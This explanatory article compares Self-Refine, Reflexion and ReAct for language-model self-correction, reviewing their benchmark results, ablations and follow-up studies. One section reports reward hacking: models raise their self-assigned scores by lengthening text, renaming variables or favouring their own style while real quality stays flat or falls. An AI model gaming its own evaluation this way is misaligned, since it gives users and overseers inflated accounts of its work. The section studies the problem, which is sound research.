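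In a further test, the model rewrote only the solutions that the answer key showed were wrong. Accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.9% for GPT-3.5, from 74.8% to 76.2% for ChatGPT and from 92.9% to 93.8% for GPT-4. The paper's text reports gains of more than five points, but the largest in its table is 4.8. The answer key identified wrong solutions but not where the mistakes were. Even with this help, GPT-3.5 fixed only about one in seven of its wrong answers and ChatGPT about one in eighteen.

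Madaan and colleagues read 70 cases from mathematics and code optimization, half of them failures, and found that most of the failures came from bad feedback. The feedback misidentified where the error was in 33% of the failures and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. Only 6% came from a bad rewrite after good feedback. In a third of the successes, the feedback was partly wrong, so the model can sometimes recover from a poor critique.

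The Self-Refine paper measures what the critique contributes by replacing it with generic advice, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", or by removing it and having the model rewrite without it.

| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimization (ChatGPT) | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Sentiment reversal (ChatGPT) | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Acronyms (GPT-3.5) | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

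Specific feedback did best in every comparison, but its advantage over generic advice was large only for sentiment reversal. In code optimization, specific feedback scored 1.5 points higher than generic advice. Simply telling ChatGPT to make the code faster produced more than half of the total gain over its first drafts, which had scored 23.9.

In two of the three tasks that Madaan and colleagues tracked, later rounds improved scores less than the first. Averaged over the three models, the code optimization score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round, then to 27.9 and 28.8 in the next two. The constrained writing score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7. Sentiment reversal improved slowly throughout, from 33.9 to 36.8 over three rounds.

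The method also needs a fairly capable model. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, often failed to write feedback in the required format, and when given ready-made feedback, it repeated its draft or invented a conversation. When ChatGPT wrote the feedback and revised Vicuna's drafts, the score on the mathematics problems rose from 24.2% to 40.5%. But ChatGPT solved 74.8% on its own, so using it alone would have worked much better than having it revise Vicuna's drafts.

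### What the first prompts left out

A revision can look good because the first draft was worse than it needed to be. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) mainly tested reasoning in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, and found that models tended to do worse when they revised without outside help. They also re-examined a constrained writing task, in which the first prompt showed ten word lists with matching sentences but never stated that the text had to include every word. The feedback prompt made this requirement clear by asking which words were missing.

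They added one line to the first prompt: "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts." The table shows the coverage scores. The reruns used a later version of the model that Madaan and colleagues call ChatGPT.

| First prompt | First draft | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as first reported | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, rerun | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| With the added instruction | 81.8 | 75.1 |

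In the rerun, one call with the full instruction and no refinement scored more than 20 points higher than seven calls with the original prompts. Refining that better draft made it worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that feedback acts as an extra prompt, which can lead the model away from an answer that was already its best. The cause may be simpler here. The new instruction asks for a paragraph, but the examples in the revision prompt are all single sentences, so the model may have dropped words as it shortened the text. A paragraph also has room for more words, which could explain part of the jump to 81.8.

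The dialogue prompts contradicted each other. In their critical survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that the first prompt listed "interesting" as a desired trait but defined it as "The response is not interesting", and defined "engaging" as not very engaging. The feedback prompt then marked replies down for being dull. The example reply "That's just the way it is" appears as a model answer in the first prompt and as a poor one, with 17 points out of 30, in the feedback prompt.

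The 74.6% vote therefore came from comparing replies that the model wrote under instructions to be dull with replies that it revised to be interesting. The human votes have the same problem, because the raters compared the same kinds of drafts. Kamoi and colleagues found a similar mismatch in sentiment reversal. Some examples for the first draft only toned a review down from very positive to positive, while the revision examples turned positive reviews into very negative ones. They didn't rerun the tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain with better prompts.

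The result for code optimization is more convincing. The first prompt showed slow programs next to faster versions, which made the goal clear, and the score depends on the program's speed rather than a judge's taste. Kamoi and colleagues list coding among the tasks with weak first prompts, but the faulty prompts they reproduce come from dialogue and sentiment reversal. Repeated sampling was still competitive. In Madaan and colleagues' comparison, an earlier few-shot method scored 35.2% by keeping the best of 16 programs and 38.3% by keeping the best of 32, while GPT-4 with Self-Refine scored 36.0%. Self-Refine needed at most four versions, and picking the best of 32 programs also requires a way to tell which is fastest.

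### When the score rises and the text does not improve

If a model scores its own drafts and revises them to raise the score, the score can go up while the quality of the text stays the same or gets worse. This is a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a measure instead of improving what it is supposed to measure.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, reran five of the original Self-Refine tasks and found that revisions in constrained writing mostly made the previous sentence longer. Longer text tends to contain more of the required words, so coverage rose even when the model ignored the feedback. In the readability task, the revisions mainly gave variables longer names.

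Jiang and colleagues also had the model choose between its earlier and later versions. It picked the later one in 46.5% of cases for acronyms, 58.7% for sentiment reversal, and between those figures for the other three tasks. These rates are not far from 50%, which suggests the model had no strong preference for revised text. The revisions could still have been better, though. In the same paper's main experiments, models choosing among their own answers rarely did better than a random pick, so they may be poor judges.

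The picture changes when the model gives each version a score. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured self-bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own output and the true score:

Bias = (1/n) Σ (model's scoreᵢ − true scoreᵢ)

In one study, six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo and refined the results for up to ten rounds. Each model scored its own translations, starting at 0 and subtracting one point for each minor error and five for each major error, down to −25. The true scores came from BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation, and one graduate student also scored a sample of the Yoruba translations by hand. All six models overrated their own work, and the bias generally grew as they refined. Measured against the student's scores, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 points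 at the first draft to 14.6 after ten rounds, with no measurable gain in quality.

One Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4's first translation called them "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. After two revisions, the translation called the rats "non-diabetic" and had replaced "At this point" with "Presently" and "he added" with "he elaborated". GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0, but the human score was still −11.

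Refinement did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to a separate automatic measure. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase another system's translations without trying to improve them. The quality fell, but the models' scores became more inflated, which suggests that they favor text in their own style. In constrained writing, the share of GPT-3.5's texts with full coverage rose from about 2% at the start to about 20% by the fifth round, after which the true score stopped rising.

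Part of the growing bias probably arises because Xu and colleagues accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. If the scores contain random errors, this rule tends to keep versions that the model has overrated, and the overrating grows as the model tries more versions. They saw this in another experiment, where the bias grew as the model chose the sample it scored highest from larger sets. Self-Refine has the same weakness wherever it returns the version with the highest score.

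Answers can also get worse. On *RefineBench* (2025), which grades answers against checklists, Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy fell from 37.1% for its first answer to 34.1% for its fifth.

The clearest comparison with human judgement comes from *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), in which one model both scored and rewrote 23 college application essays over five rounds. Human raters scored every version from 1 to 10 using the same rubric, with three raters per essay, and no rater saw two versions of the same essay. With GPT-3.5, the model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the model and the human raters. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human scores were rising by the end.

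Pan and colleagues then had a second GPT-3.5 judge score each essay without the earlier drafts and comments. Its scores stayed close to the human ones. When judge and author were given different numbers of previous rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant. A fresh judge therefore seems to help, and Self-Refine's feedback step is already close to one because it receives only the current draft. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the models that Xu and colleagues tested also received only the latest version and still overrated it.

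Using a different company's model as the judge may not be enough either. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that after training against a model judge, judges from other model families also missed the resulting errors. Such training involves much stronger optimization than a few rounds of revision.

Accurate outside information did help in the translation experiments. Xu and colleagues replaced the self-feedback with comments from InstructScore, an evaluation model that could read the reference translation. It marked the location, type and severity of each error but didn't supply the correction. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved steadily, and GPT-4 corrected its translation about rats to describe four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes. But the comments relied on a reference translation, so they were a kind of oracle label.

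## How does Reflexion learn from a failed attempt?

Self-Refine rewrites an answer within a single attempt, whereas Reflexion starts after an attempt has failed. The agent writes a lesson from the failure and restarts the task with that lesson in its prompt. In a simulated house, for example, every object returns to its original place, and the agent keeps only the lesson from the earlier attempt.

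Shinn and colleagues divide the system into four parts:

- The actor, Mₐ, attempts the task. It is a language model that can use ReAct, chain of thought or ordinary code generation.
- The evaluator, Mₑ, scores the trajectory. In most of the experiments the score is just success or failure.
- The self-reflection model, Mₛᵣ, reads the failed trajectory and its score and writes the reflection. It is a language model with a different prompt from the actor's.
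- The memory, mem, stores the reflections and supplies them to the actor on the next attempt.

Shinn and colleagues call the trajectory short-term memory and the stored reflections long-term memory. Even the long-term memory only helps with further attempts at the same task, so a lesson from one simulated house does not carry over to the next.

### The loop, step by step

1. The actor attempts the task with an empty memory and produces a trajectory τ₀.
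2. The evaluator computes a score, rₜ = Mₑ(τₜ). If the attempt succeeded, the process stops.
3. The self-reflection model writes a reflection, srₜ = Mₛᵣ(τₜ, rₜ, mem).
4. The system adds srₜ to the memory and drops the oldest reflection if the memory is full.
5. The environment resets, and the actor tries again with the stored reflections in its prompt.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until an attempt succeeds or the system reaches its limit on attempts. The memory holds at most one reflection for programming and three for ALFWorld and HotPotQA. With a cap of three, an agent on its fifth attempt sees the lessons from its second, third and fourth attempts but not its first, so it could repeat the mistake that the first lesson warned about. Some later systems, such as the agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), still store at most three reflections despite their longer context windows.

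In ALFWorld, the reflection prompt tells the model that it failed and asks for a concise new plan that names the actions it should have taken, not a summary of the environment. Two examples follow, each pairing a failed trajectory with a suitable reflection. In one, the agent is supposed to heat a mug but keeps examining the same stove burner. The reflection says that repeating the action didn't help and lists the correct steps.

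### What "verbal reinforcement" borrows

Shinn and colleagues describe their method as verbal reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's policy π_θ(a | s), the probability of action a in state s, depends on adjustable parameters θ. Many training methods change the parameters in whichever direction increases the expected reward J:

θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

Here ∇J(θ) is the gradient, the direction in which J rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Reflexion also has a policy, but its parameters are θ = {Mₐ, mem}. The model Mₐ never changes, so all the learning takes place in the memory:

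mem ← mem + srₜ

The evaluator's score serves as the reward. The reflection is meant to solve credit assignment, or working out which of many actions caused the result. An agent that fails after 30 actions learns from the score only that it failed. Reinforcement learning gradually finds the bad action by comparing many attempts. In Reflexion, a language model reads a single trajectory and writes down which action was the mistake and what the agent should have done instead. Shinn and colleagues compare the reflection to a "semantic" gradient because it gives the agent a direction for improvement.

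A person can read what the agent learned, and if the reflection correctly identifies why the attempt failed, a single failure may be enough to fix the problem. But unlike a gradient, which is computed from the rewards, a reflection is the model's guess about the cause, and nothing in the loop checks it before the next attempt. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee of success and relies on the model's ability to evaluate itself. They also warn that it can get stuck on a mediocre strategy, as other forms of policy optimization can.

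Reflexion doesn't change the model's weights, so clearing the memory erases everything the agent has learned. *ReTTT* (2026) instead trains the model on its reflections while it is in use, which stores the experience in the weights.

### Who decides that an attempt has failed

Reflexion needs an evaluator for each kind of task, and Shinn and colleagues used three different ones.

| Task | How the system detects failure | Where the signal comes from |
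|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | The answer doesn't exactly match the key | The benchmark |
| ALFWorld | The agent repeats itself or takes more than 30 actions | A hand-written rule |
| Code | The program fails a unit test | Tests written by the model and run by an interpreter |

On HotPotQA, the agent submits an answer and receives an oracle label that tells it whether the answer is correct. If a question has only two possible answers, a label of "incorrect" identifies the right one. For example, one question asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. In a trajectory that Shinn and colleagues published, the agent first answered Doherty and learned that this was incorrect. On its next attempt, it credited both musicians with seven bands but still concluded that Craig had been in more, which was the right answer.

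Exact match can also mislead the agent by rejecting a correct answer because of its wording. Shinn and colleagues tried comparing answers by meaning instead, but this accepted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones, so they went back to exact match. *MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a version of Reflexion with several critics, describes a run in which the agent's first answer was correct in substance and the feedback led the agent away from that answer.

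The ALFWorld rule flags an attempt if the agent repeats an action and keeps getting the same response, which Shinn and colleagues call hallucination, or if the attempt runs past 30 actions, which they call inefficient planning. The rule detects only failure. The system checks for success by querying the game engine after every action, so this signal also comes from outside the model.

For coding tasks, the model writes tests from the problem description. The system discards any that are not valid code and keeps up to six. It then runs the program on them and gives the results to the self-reflection model. If the test itself is correct, a failed test is more informative than a bare "incorrect" because it shows which input caused the problem.

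### The mug and the desk lamp

One of the ALFWorld games asks the agent to examine a mug with a desk lamp. To do this, it has to hold the mug and switch on the lamp. The room has two desks, six drawers, six shelves and a few other places to look. The main events of the first attempt were:

1. The agent planned to find a mug and then a lamp, and began searching the drawers.
2. It reached desk 1, which had both a mug and a desk lamp on it, and took the mug.
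3. It wrote that it now needed to find a desk lamp and tried to go to desk 1, where it already was. Nothing happened.
4. It went to desk 2, which had no lamp, and wrote that it had found one.
5. It tried to use the lamp twice. Nothing happened either time, and the attempt ended in failure.

The agent could have finished after step 2 by switching on the lamp in front of it. Instead, it moved away from the lamp and then hallucinated one on the other desk.

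The reflection gave a different explanation, which was that the model should have looked for the lamp before the mug. The reflection also included the lamp's location, desk 1, and a plan to go there, find the lamp and then look for the mug.

On the second attempt, the agent went straight to desk 1. It then wrote the same plan as before, with the mug first and the lamp second, ignoring the advice about the order. It took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded. The reflection helped by sending it directly to a desk that had both objects on it. An agent that retried without reflections needed six attempts to solve the same game.

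The model may have copied its advice about the order of the search from its prompt. This is a simpler explanation than the one Shinn and colleagues give, which is that the agent recognized a flaw in its search. One of the two example reflections in the prompt is about a bowl and a desk lamp in a room with the same list of furniture. In that example, the agent should have looked for the lamp before the bowl, and the lamp was on desk 1. The model's reflection repeats this text almost word for word, with "mug" in place of "bowl". The lamp's location, which is the useful part, is also the same, so the model may have copied that too. Bhambri and colleagues similarly concluded that ReAct's success in ALFWorld depended on examples that closely matched the task.

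The agent also succeeded despite bad advice from its reflection on a HotPotQA question about an actor who appeared in the film *Grown-Ups* and the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*. On its first attempt, the agent looked up Gorden Kaye, the star of the sitcom, and answered with the name of his character, but Kaye was not in the film. In its reflection, the agent recommended searching for Kaye, which it had already done. On the second attempt, it looked up Sam Kelly, who was in both, and answered correctly.

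In these two cases, success on a later attempt is poor evidence that the diagnosis was right. Both cases are only illustrations, but *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) reports, from logs of the original experiments, that agents there also stored false reflections and repeated them over many attempts.

### The original results

The table shows the main results from 2023. The HotPotQA and programming results are for GPT-4, and the ALFWorld result is for a GPT-3 model. MBPP is a collection of short Python problems written by crowd workers, and LeetCode Hard is a set of 40 difficult problems from a programming website. For the Rust rows, Shinn and colleagues translated problems from the Python benchmarks into Rust.

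| Task | Without Reflexion (%) | With Reflexion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 75 | 97 |
| HotPotQA, ReAct | 39 | 51 |
| HotPotQA, chain of thought with the articles supplied | 68 | 80 |
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest problems) | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| LeetCode Hard, Python | 7.5 | 15.0 |

In ALFWorld, the agent completed 63% of the games on its first attempt. When it retried without reflections, the total rose to 75%. With reflections, it completed 130 of the 134 games over 12 attempts. These scores count a game as completed if any attempt succeeded, so they are not comparable with the single-attempt scores that Yao and colleagues reported for ReAct. Reflections eliminated all the failures from inefficient planning, but the agent was still repeating itself in the four games that remained unsolved.

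The HotPotQA tests used 100 questions, so the ReAct agent's 12-point gain means it answered 12 more questions correctly. Shinn and colleagues also let the agents retry their wrong answers without reflections, and this produced no additional correct answers. This suggested that the gain came from reflection and not from extra chances. In one example, the agent retrying without reflections made the same two searches and got the same responses.

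Later work did not confirm the benefit of reflection. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o mini up to five attempts at each of 100 HotPotQA questions. The agent's score rose from 36% to 50% without any memory of its failures, and it finished at 49% with reflections. In that set-up, the extra attempts alone account for the improvement.

Ozer and colleagues roughly reproduced the original scores. On HotPotQA with GPT-3.5, the score rose from 32% to 44% over five attempts. This gain was smaller than in the first version of the Reflexion paper, which gave a final score of 51% in its abstract and 54% in its results section. On HumanEval with GPT-4, the score rose from 81.7% to 89.4%, which is close to the original result.

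Reflexion's 91% on HumanEval attracted attention in 2023 because it was well above GPT-4's own score. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) later reported 92.1% for GPT-4o and 94.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a single program per problem. Reflexion's advantage is in doubt even for GPT-4. In a rerun for *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), it scored 87.8% with a later version of the model, which scored 89.6% on its own.

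### Why the score fell on MBPP

GPT-4 alone solved about 80% of the problems in each of two Python benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Adding Reflexion raised the HumanEval score by 11 points but lowered the MBPP score by 3. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to the tests the model wrote.

A false pass occurs when a wrong program passes all the tests the model wrote for it. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the program returns the last number instead. If the only test uses the list 1, 2, 3, the program passes and the system submits it without writing a reflection. Among programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, so Reflexion stopped too early much more often on MBPP.

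This explains why the method had less to gain on MBPP, but it can't fully explain why the score fell. A false pass leaves in place a program that would have been wrong without Reflexion too. The score could fall below GPT-4's own only if Reflexion produced wrong programs for some problems that GPT-4 had solved alone. The Rust version of MBPP also had a false-pass rate of about 16%, yet its score rose by 4.5 points.

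False failures are a more likely cause of the three-point drop. When a faulty test rejects a correct program, the model may break the program while trying to satisfy the test. Among the Python programs that failed the model's own tests, 59% on MBPP were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues consider false failures less harmful than false passes because the model can notice that the test is wrong and leave the program alone, but it probably didn't always notice. Random variation between runs could also explain part of the drop.

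Later studies found the same two problems. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) describes how weak tests let faulty code pass, which ends debugging too early, while incorrect tests lead to new errors in working code. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten tests for each HumanEval problem. About 90% of the expected outputs were right, but all ten were right for only 59% of the problems. After one round of debugging with details of the failed tests, GPT-4o's score fell from 92.1% to 89.0%. With the benchmark's own tests, it rose from 92.1% to 93.9%.

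Chen and colleagues state that Reflexion checked each program against the hidden benchmark tests before repairing it. This check would protect correct programs from harmful edits, and part of the HumanEval gain would then depend on the hidden test results. Shinn and colleagues instead say that only the self-written tests guide the revisions. The loss on MBPP fits Shinn and colleagues' description better, because with the check, Reflexion would not have edited a program that had already passed the hidden tests.

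### Tests and reflections separately

Shinn and colleagues removed the tests and the reflections one at a time to find out which parts of the method mattered for code. They used GPT-4 on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.60 |
| Reflection without tests | 0.52 |
| Tests without reflection | 0.60 |
| Tests and reflection | 0.68 |

Without tests, the model could not reliably detect when a program was finished. It kept revising, broke some programs that had been correct, and did worse than it did without revision. Madaan and colleagues found a related weakness in mathematics, where the model usually missed its own errors.

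When the model had tests but no reflection, it tried to repair failed programs without first explaining why they had failed. Shinn and colleagues report that the tests caught errors but the repairs did not fix them. The score improved only when the model had both a failed test and a written explanation. But each gap of eight percentage points is only four problems, so the experiment supports, but does not firmly establish, the conclusion that both are needed.

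Another experiment tested whether the agent needs a reflection or only a record of its last attempt. The code released by Shinn, Cassano and colleagues has four memory settings for HotPotQA: the agent can be given nothing from its previous attempt, the full trajectory, the reflection, or both. The experiment used chain of thought and supplied the relevant Wikipedia articles, so the agent only had to reason about them. Adding a reflection to the last trajectory raised accuracy by eight percentage points.

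This is the best evidence in the paper that the reflection itself helps. Both agents were told that their previous answer was wrong and were given the trajectory that led to it, so neither had an advantage from the answer key. A written lesson may help by stating the mistake explicitly, whereas an unedited trajectory may make the model more likely to repeat the same reasoning. But the difference of eight percentage points is only eight questions, and the experiment does not show how often the lessons were accurate.

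### Where Reflexion did not help

Reflexion made no difference with a weak model. Shinn and colleagues tested StarChat-beta, a small open model for programming, on HumanEval, and it averaged 26% over eight runs both with and without Reflexion. They conclude that only stronger models can write useful self-corrections. Vicuna-13B had a similar problem with Self-Refine.

Reflexion failed on WebShop even with a stronger model. After four attempts at 100 shopping requests, the success rate had risen from 33% to 35% with reflections and from 33% to 34% without them. Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment because the agent was not improving and its reflections were not helpful.

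The Reflexion paper gives two explanations for the method's poor results in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The first version attributes them to the shop's search engine, since good planning doesn't help if the right product never appears in the results. The final version argues that Reflexion struggles with tasks that require a lot of varied exploration. An ALFWorld agent can see which objects and places are available, and a Wikipedia search often works with an imprecise query. In WebShop, the agent may have to try a very different query, but a reflection on the last one tends to suggest a small change to it.

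Reflexion does help some newer models on WebShop. Bai and colleagues gave three models up to six attempts at each of 100 WebShop requests. Compared with retrying without memory, Reflexion raised the success rate from 39% to 55% for GPT-5.4 nano and from 45% to 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but lowered it from 50% to 46% for GLM-4.7-FlashX. In one of the failures, the agent kept following its own explanation of what had gone wrong and didn't find a suitable product in six attempts. The agent without memory tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt.

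Another limit that Shinn and colleagues mention is that the memory is a simple list that drops its oldest entries. They suggest that a searchable database might work better. They also point out that unit tests don't suit all code. A test compares a program's output with a fixed expected value, which is hard to specify if the output is random, depends on the hardware or an outside service, or comes from several processes running at once.

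## How do the three differ in critique, memory and action?

A ReAct agent can change its plan between actions, whereas Self-Refine makes changes only after a complete draft and Reflexion only after a failed attempt. In the table, T is the number of steps in an attempt, R the number of rounds of critique and revision, and K the number of attempts. The entries in the Reflexion column apply when the actor works step by step, as in ReAct, and the evaluator is not a language model.

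| | ReAct | Self-Refine | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| When critique happens | During the attempt, if a thought happens to contain it | After each complete draft | After a failed attempt |
| Correctness signal | None built in, though an observation may reveal a mistake | The model's own judgement | An evaluator, such as an answer key, a rule or unit tests |
| What it keeps | All thoughts, actions and observations | All drafts and critiques | One to three short lessons |
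| For how long | One attempt | One task | All attempts at the same task |
| New information | Yes, from tools | No | The evaluator's verdict, and whatever the actor's tools return |
| Environment reset | No | No environment | Yes, before each new attempt |
| Model calls | T | 1 + 2R | KT + (K − 1) |

ReAct has no separate step for critique. *DocSync* (Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes it as following a "forward-only trajectory" without proofreading its final output. This is accurate for the answer, which the agent submits unchecked, but the agent can still write a thought that a search was unhelpful and change its plan.

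### What each pattern remembers

A ReAct agent reads its whole trajectory before each step and discards it when the attempt ends. Self-Refine also keeps its history only until it returns an answer. For example, its prompt for the third revision contains the task, the three earlier drafts and a critique of each.

Reflexion normally discards the trajectory at the reset and keeps only a lesson of a few sentences, which saves space in the context window. Shinn and colleagues describe the reflection as partly a summary, which spares the agent from searching again for an object it has already found. But anything the model leaves out of the lesson is lost.

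Programming is an exception because the model also sees its previous program and the test results when it tries again. This version of Reflexion resembles a Self-Refine revision, but it uses real tests instead of the model's opinion.

None of the three patterns carries anything over to a different task, but some later methods do. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, describes one called ExpeL, which extracts general rules from past mistakes and applies them to new tasks.

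### What can come in from outside

Every word in a Self-Refine prompt comes from the user, the person who wrote the examples, or the model itself, so a critique can point out something the model overlooked but can't supply a fact it never learned. The same survey contrasts Self-Refine with CRITIC, which must check a revision with a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, before accepting it.

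In Reflexion, the actor always receives the evaluator's verdict, but whether it can get any other outside information depends on the type of actor. An actor that uses ReAct can search again, but one that uses only chain of thought cannot. Shinn and colleagues give an example in which a chain-of-thought actor had to name the profession that the writers John Lanchester and Alan Dean Foster share. It answered "novelist and screenwriter", which the evaluator marked incorrect. Its reflection recommended better research into both writers' backgrounds, although it had no tools for research. On the next attempt it answered "novelist", which was correct. The verdict was the only new outside information it had, but since the first answer listed two professions, dropping one was an obvious next guess.

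Reflexion also needs a task it can restart. An agent that has sent an email or paid for an order can't undo this by resetting. Self-Refine avoids the problem because it only writes and revises text before it returns its answer.

### How the number of calls grows

In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) ran Self-Refine for three rounds on mathematics problems. This took seven calls per question, one for the first answer and two for each round. In Mirzaei's version of Reflexion, the model made each attempt in a single call and evaluated its own answers. This took up to ten calls per question, one for the first attempt and nine for three rounds of judging, reflecting and trying again.

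The calls also get longer as the history grows. If each ReAct step adds 100 tokens, the twentieth call includes 1,900 tokens of history, not counting the instructions and examples, and the first 20 calls include 19,000 in total. The total is 78,000 for a single 40-step attempt but 38,000 for two 20-step attempts, plus a short reflection in each call of the second attempt. Resetting the history keeps the prompts short, but the agent may have to repeat work.

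### One question, three patterns

A HotPotQA question in the Reflexion paper asks which role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* an actor from *Grown-Ups* is best known for. The answer is Captain Hans Geering, played by Sam Kelly. Shinn and colleagues published two attempts by an agent that combined ReAct with Reflexion. They did not run Self-Refine on the question, so the Self-Refine part of this example is hypothetical.

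**Self-Refine (constructed).**

1. The model drafts an answer from memory: René Artois, the café owner at the centre of the sitcom.
2. Its critique is that nothing in the answer shows that the actor who played Artois was in *Grown-Ups*.
3. If the model remembers the cast of *Grown-Ups*, it can correct the answer to Geering. If it doesn't, it can only keep Artois or guess another role.

This critique meets Madaan and colleagues' standard for good feedback because it is specific and tells the model what to check. But the model cannot look up the cast, so another round of critique would not produce the cast list.

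**ReAct (from the paper, first attempt).**

1. The agent searches for *Grown-Ups* and learns that it is a 1980 BBC television film. The page names six of its actors, including Sam Kelly.
2. It searches for *'Allo 'Allo!* and finds no page, probably because it put the title in quotation marks. The tool returns a list of similar titles, which begins with the right one and also includes Gorden Kaye.
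3. It searches for Kaye and reads that he played René Artois.
4. It answers "René Artois", which is incorrect.

When the second search failed, the agent tried a different query within the same attempt. Yao and colleagues call this search reformulation. Self-Refine has no equivalent because it doesn't search. Here the agent reformulated badly, choosing a name from the list of suggestions instead of the cast list it had just read. A better third step (invented here for illustration) would have been a thought that the actor must be one of the six in the film, followed by a search for Sam Kelly. The agent could then have answered correctly on its first attempt, without reflection.

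**Reflexion (from the paper, between the attempts and after).**

1. The answer key shows that "René Artois" is wrong.
2. The agent writes a reflection that blames the title it searched for and recommends searching for Kaye.
3. On the second attempt, it searches for *Grown-Ups* again.
4. It searches for Sam Kelly, reads that he played Captain Hans Geering, and answers correctly.

The agent had to repeat the search for *Grown-Ups* because its reflection did not mention the cast. A more helpful reflection, invented here as an example, would have been, "I chose an actor who was not in *Grown-Ups*. Next time I will look up the members of its cast." Reflexion can carry this kind of search plan into the next attempt, and the agent went on to do much the same thing despite its actual reflection.

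The agent picked Kelly from six names without trying the others. It may have been lucky, or the model may already have connected Kelly with the sitcom. In the second case, a good critique might have been enough for Self-Refine to find the answer too.

### How the patterns fit together

ReAct chooses the actions within an attempt, and Reflexion determines what carries over to the next one, so the two combine easily. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ReAct as prompt-based and Reflexion as a Python program that uses the same model in several roles. That program can work with any method of choosing actions that produces a trajectory for the model to reflect on.

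*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of self-correction methods, reproduces the combined prompt. It contains four parts, in this order:

- the ReAct instructions and example trajectories
- the reflections from earlier attempts
- the question
- a scratchpad with the thoughts, actions and observations of the current attempt

In Reflexion, the scratchpad starts empty on each attempt and grows with every step, while the reflections change only between attempts. The agent has no reflections on the first attempt, so it is an ordinary ReAct agent.

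*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses this arrangement with a limit of two attempts. If the ReAct agent fails, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the trajectory in a separate call, with the middle of any long observation removed, and writes a reflection. The reflection is added to the standing instructions for the second attempt.

Self-Refine can run inside a single step of an agent's attempt. In one baseline in *Turbo Harness* (2026), a paper on adapting the software around an agent to each task, the agent proposes an action, criticises it and revises it before the software carries it out. The critique still adds no new information, but it comes before the action takes effect, which could help where a mistake is irreversible. One round of critique per action raises a ten-step attempt from ten model calls to 30, and two such attempts with a reflection between them take 61.

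### One name, several procedures

Later papers use the names loosely, so a score labelled "Reflexion" may come from a different procedure than the one in the original paper. A reader has to check the appendix or the code to find out what the system did.

*MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) includes code for a component called ReflexionAgent, which the same listing also names "Self-Refine (Reflexion)". The model writes an answer, is prompted to find possible errors in it, and tries again with all its earlier answers and critiques in the prompt. This repeats for up to five rounds, stopping early if the critique marks the answer as definitely correct. The component has no outside evaluator, no reset and no store of lessons, so it is effectively Self-Refine. *MAS-ZERO* (2025), an earlier paper with the same first author, labels almost identical code "Self-Refine".

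The component often revised nothing. It made 518 calls on 198 graduate-level science questions. Drafting and checking each answer once took 396 of those calls, and each revised answer needed at least two more. The model therefore revised at most 61 answers, and at least 137 were single chains of thought that had passed one check.

Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy also use the name Reflexion for a loop of drafting, critique and revision. Their system updates software documentation, and its critic compares each draft with the code. On 32 test examples, the loop raised the average score from a model judge from 3.25 to 3.44 out of 5. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the final score runs from 2.87 to 4.00, so the gain is small compared with the uncertainty. Because the loop revises a draft, even a larger gain would not show that lessons from a failed attempt help with the next one.

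Replacing the evaluator can change a method just as much. Mirzaei never reveals the correct answer to any method, so Reflexion stops once the model judges its own answer correct. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, approved its answers to all 300 questions, although only 74% were correct on GSM8K and 46% on a set of competition problems. It never wrote a reflection, so its "Reflexion" score is the score of one chain of thought. Mirzaei points this out and adds a version that always retries, but also describes the self-judging version as the method that Shinn and colleagues published. Their HotPotQA agent was instead told when its answer didn't match the answer key.

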